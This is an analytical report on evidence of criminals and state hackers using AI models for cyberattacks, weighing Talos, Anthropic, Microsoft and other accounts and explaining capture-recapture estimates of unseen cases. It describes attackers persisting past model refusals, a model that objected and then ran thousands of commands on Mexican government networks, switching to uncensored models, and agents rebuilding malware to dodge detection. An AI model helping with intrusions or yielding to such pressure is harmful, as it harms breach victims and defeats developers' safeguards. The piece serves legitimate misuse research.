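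Talos's analysts read the prompts and code, judged how well each operator understood the work, and compared that with what the operation achieved. They sorted the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for security flaws, sometimes for legitimate rewards. They then described about ten operators, chosen to show the range of what they had found, so the cases can't be used to tell which kind of operator is most common.

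One operator with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for knocking websites offline with floods of traffic. The operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions but couldn't fix the tool without the model, which had begun to refuse. A more successful French-speaking operator turned published research on a web flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files held data from 54 targets, but some of the system's features did not work as advertised. The most capable operator was the group behind a toolkit called Hephaestus, which ran intrusions from first reconnaissance to lasting access without human action and succeeded several times, mostly in Southeast Asia.

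Talos concluded from cases like these that an actor's skill "largely determines" how much AI can do for them. Novices could make malicious tools that technically worked but lacked the expertise to improve them.

The files also record many failures. A Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without one successful login. A Chinese-speaking operator's assistant performed more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's cameras but failed to take over the server it attacked. A developer that publishes notable cases would probably leave out the Brazilian case, so attackers' own files may give a fairer picture of how often AI-assisted hacking fails.

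Evidence gathered outside the AI developers doesn't always show what the AI contributed. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency and used AI to run servers, but none of the conversations that Talos recovered directly connected AI to the mining software. Some of the activity may not have been criminal at all. A Brazilian operator may have been a consultant with permission for part of the work, and another workspace appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher earning rewards for reporting security flaws.

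Talos also concluded that safeguards gave little protection on any company's models, although some models refused some requests. The sample probably makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because people who give up after the first refusal leave few files to find.

### Whether skill still matters

Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion about skill in September 2026. It wrote that the main difference between state hackers and criminals is "no longer sophistication but intent". Its data on banned accounts had shown only a weak link between skill and the rest of the risk score.

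Anthropic and Talos may be describing different effects of AI. Suppose that without AI a novice could break into 1 organisation a year and an expert 10, and that with AI the figures are 5 and 50. Anthropic would be right that novices can now do what once took far more skill. Talos would also be right that skill decides how much people get out of AI, because the expert gains 40 break-ins a year and the novice 4. If the expert's figure had risen only to 12, AI would have narrowed the gap between them. Neither company has figures for the same people before and after they began to use AI, so neither can rule out either pattern.

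Selection could also make the two conclusions differ. Most of the novices in Anthropic's published cases did something notable, so the cases overstate what a typical novice can do. Talos sees only actors who left files where somebody could find them, so its skilled operators are probably the careless ones. If careful experts achieve more, Talos has understated the value of skill. But if bigger operations leave more files behind, experts who built something large would be more likely to enter the collection than those who achieved little, and skill would look more useful than it is.

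A separate problem is that Talos inferred skill from results, citing the French-speaking operator's faulty code as a sign of modest ability. If poor results count as evidence of low skill, the two will be correlated regardless of how AI affects results. A better test would measure skill using evidence from before the operation, such as code the person wrote before using AI.

A case Amazon investigated gives each side some support. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how an unsophisticated, Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* quotes the researchers' description of a "low-to-medium-skilled actor". That is a lot of victims for someone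 of modest ability. But Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker found management pages open to the internet and logged in with weak passwords to accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. The case is good evidence that AI can help someone carry out easy attacks at scale, but it gives no reason to think this person could have beaten a strong defence.

### Whether the developers already knew

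No AI developer appears to have said whether it noticed the firewall campaign before Amazon reported it, so the case can't show how well developers detect misuse. More evidence is available on a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies, which the Israeli start-up Gambit Security made public in February 2026.

According to a Bloomberg story republished in Claims Journal (2026), Gambit was testing new ways to watch hackers online when it found publicly accessible evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude. Check Point, another security firm, says researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. By Gambit's account, the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first objected to the requests but later complied and ran thousands of commands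 on government networks.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. That wording suggests that Gambit's information came first, though Anthropic's own systems may have already flagged some of the accounts. If they had, that did not prevent a large theft. OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to misuse its models, that the models had refused, and that it valued Gambit's outreach. Gambit, however, says that ChatGPT advised the hacker on moving through the networks and on the odds of being caught. Nobody outside the two companies can check when either first noticed the hacker's activity.

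Gambit's account needs checking too. The company announced $61 million in funding on the same day as its findings. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The figure of 195 million records is larger than Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Among later accounts, Live Science attributes the attack to a small group and Check Point describes a single operator, but both put the number of agencies at nine.

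Anthropic's September report covers the months in which the Mexican breach happened, but the breach is not among its six hacking cases. It seems to meet the standard of "notable and novel". Anthropic may have left it out because the press had already covered it, and the company had not hidden the case, since it confirmed the bans to Bloomberg. But someone who read only the report would not learn that a hacker had used Claude against a national tax authority. The omission is direct evidence that serious cases, as well as dull ones, are left out of published reports.

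The outsiders' discovery had its own selection effect. Gambit found this hacker because the evidence was on a server that anyone could access. A hacker who made the same requests but locked the server might still be unknown to everyone except, possibly, the AI developers.

### Models that no developer can watch

Talos describes a Spanish-speaking operator who targeted apps on the messaging service Telegram and spent a lot of time trying to persuade a commercial-style model with safeguards to help. When it kept refusing, the operator switched to an uncensored model and made quick progress, so the first model's developer could have seen only the refusals. In at least one case, the resulting AI agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

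Talos could see both halves because it had the attacker's files. Such files are one of the few direct sources on what people do with open-weight models, but Talos was mainly looking at logs from cloud-based tools, so its collection probably underrepresents attackers who have only used private models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examines uncensored models and shows how many are available. But a novelist or a safety researcher can download the same model as a scammer, so a catalogue of models doesn't show what attackers do with them.

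Criminal forums provide evidence about AI tools regardless of which model they use. People there advertise tools, ask for help and complain about what they bought, including tools that run privately. But an advert doesn't prove that anyone has carried out an attack, only that someone is selling a tool, and it may misdescribe the product. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in Anthropic's September report, sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model while its software stole their Anthropic account credentials. A researcher counting such adverts would have recorded access to Claude that the buyers never got.

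People post on forums when they need to buy, sell or learn something, so the posters probably include many dealers and beginners but few state hackers, who have colleagues to ask. One seller can post the same offer in many places, and serious buyers may move to private chats before saying what they want the tool for. Forums are therefore a better guide to what criminals want from AI, and when they started wanting it, than to how often they use it.

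Governments may leave no such trail. Tiffany Saade, the Cisco researcher who suspected the GTG-1002 hackers of wanting attention, told CyberScoop that in their position she "would probably build something in-house". If capable states think as she does, developers' reports would leave out the best state hackers and include only those who lacked a private model, didn't mind exposure or wanted it.

The suspected Russian espionage group GTG-20006 fits this argument poorly, because it took care to stay hidden and so is unlikely to have chosen Claude in order to be seen. Anthropic found that the group had built its work around Claude and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations and switched off read receipts so that victims would not notice it copying their WhatsApp conversations.

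Attackers can also make their use of a commercial model harder to detect. The French-speaking hacktivist in the same report rotated stolen API keys so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. The trade in stolen keys suggests that many criminals prefer these models to ones they could run for free, though a government with its own laboratory might choose differently.

Saade's objection still holds in part, because a state can use a private model for its most sensitive work and a commercial one for the rest, much as the Chinese propagandists in OpenAI's February 2026 report divided their work between models. The commercial model's developer would then see that the state was active but get a misleading idea of what it was doing.

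### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Suppose that an AI developer lists 40 operations that used its models in a given year, a security firm lists 30 that it found independently, and six are on both lists. The developer has caught six of the firm's 30, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all operations, its 40 cases are 20% of the total, which must be 200:

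40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two lists together contain 64 different operations, which leaves about 136 of the estimated 200 on neither. Only six cases appear on both lists, so by chance alone the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 520. Even so, this estimate would be more informative about the hidden cases than either list alone.

The calculation assumes that the firm's list covers the same population as the developer's. If ten of the firm's 30 operations never used the developer's models, they could not have appeared on the developer's list, and the correct estimate is 40 × 20 ÷ 6, or about 133. The firm would therefore need to know which model each attacker used, but an investigator who can examine only a victim's computer often can't tell. The method also can't count attackers who used only private models, because they would never appear on the developer's list, however good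 its detection is.

The method also assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more likely to appear on the other, which is false if the firm and the developer share intelligence. Suppose the firm tells the developer about six more of its cases, and the developer investigates and adds them. The developer now has 46 cases and shares 12 with the firm. The estimate falls to 46 × 30 ÷ 12, or 115, though the number of operations hasn't changed. With the tips, the developer appears to catch 40% of what the firm finds, though it catches only 20% on its own.

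Analysts could correct for this by removing from the developer's list any case that began with a tip from the firm. They would need to know how each investigation began, but developers often leave that out of their reports.

Some operations are easier than others for both organisations to notice, even if the two never communicate. In this invented example, 100 operations are easy to notice and 1,000 are hard.

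| | Operations | On the developer's list | On the firm's list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| All | 1,100 | 40 | 30 | 6.1 |

As before, the lists contain 40 and 30 cases, with about six in common, so the estimate is still about 200, but the true number is 1,100. Almost all the shared cases involve careless or noisy operators, so the overlap provides almost no information about the quiet ones.

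The estimate can also be too high. A developer may be best at noticing people who ask openly for malware, and a security firm at noticing attacks on its customers. Suppose there are 100 operations of each kind. The developer catches 36% of the first kind and 4% of the second, while the firm catches 3% and 27%. The lists still have 40 and 30 cases, but they would share only about two, and the estimate would be around 560 instead of the true 200. Analysts can reduce errors in both directions by making separate estimates for each kind of operation, if they have enough shared cases in each, or by adding a third list, such as complaints to the police. Neither method corrects for differences in visibility that nobody has thought to record.

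### One operation on several lists

GTG-20006 is a real example of overlap and shows how hard this calculation would be with actual reports. On July 31, 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign it calls CaptiveCrunch, which it attributed to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Hackers had taken control of guest Wi-Fi at hotels and other venues, sent travellers to fake login pages and offered them malware disguised as software updates. Anthropic published its case in September, describing the same method and referring to Microsoft's report.

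The two companies' accounts also match in smaller details. Anthropic lists malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found a program posing as a "Cloud Sync Service", with a control panel under a similar name. Both companies describe malware that stops the victim's security software from updating.

Microsoft and Anthropic saw very different parts of the operation. Microsoft described in detail how the malware behaved on victims' computers. Anthropic saw more than 20 intended or actual targets, the theft of mailboxes from drone-component makers, and a break-in at a North African government technology authority that exposed more than 300,000 national identity records. Microsoft also had less direct evidence of what AI had done. It inferred from one program's tidy style and full comments that the author "might have" used AI to write it. It stated without qualification that AI supported a significant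 portion of the operations, but it may have learned this from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it thanked for helping with the investigation.

Because Microsoft and Anthropic worked together, both were much more likely to report this operation than if each had worked alone, so the case can't count as an accidental overlap. The security firm ReliaQuest had published findings on part of the campaign on July 23, and its cases would make a more independent second list if it had no help from the developers.

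But an analyst who matched the lists by the name of the hacking group would then have recorded one operation as two. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* reports that ReliaQuest thought the methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, whereas the American and British governments place Midnight Blizzard in the foreign intelligence service. In the example with six shared cases, failing to match two of them would raise the estimate from 200 to 300.

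Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Anthropic's single case covers hotel Wi-Fi, phishing, stolen WhatsApp accounts, camera services and the North African break-in. Microsoft gave the Wi-Fi campaign its own name, and another firm could reasonably list each of the other activities separately.

Outside observers can also follow an operation that a developer can no longer see. Cybernews' *Russian hackers found in hotel chain WiFis, targeting travelers* describes research by Black Lotus Labs, which linked at least 70 compromised networks to the campaign over the summer. The researchers thought the hackers had probably broken into three companies that manage Wi-Fi for seven of the ten largest American hotel chains. The attacks continued with new domains and addresses after the first public reports, so neither publicity nor the loss of some Claude accounts ended them.
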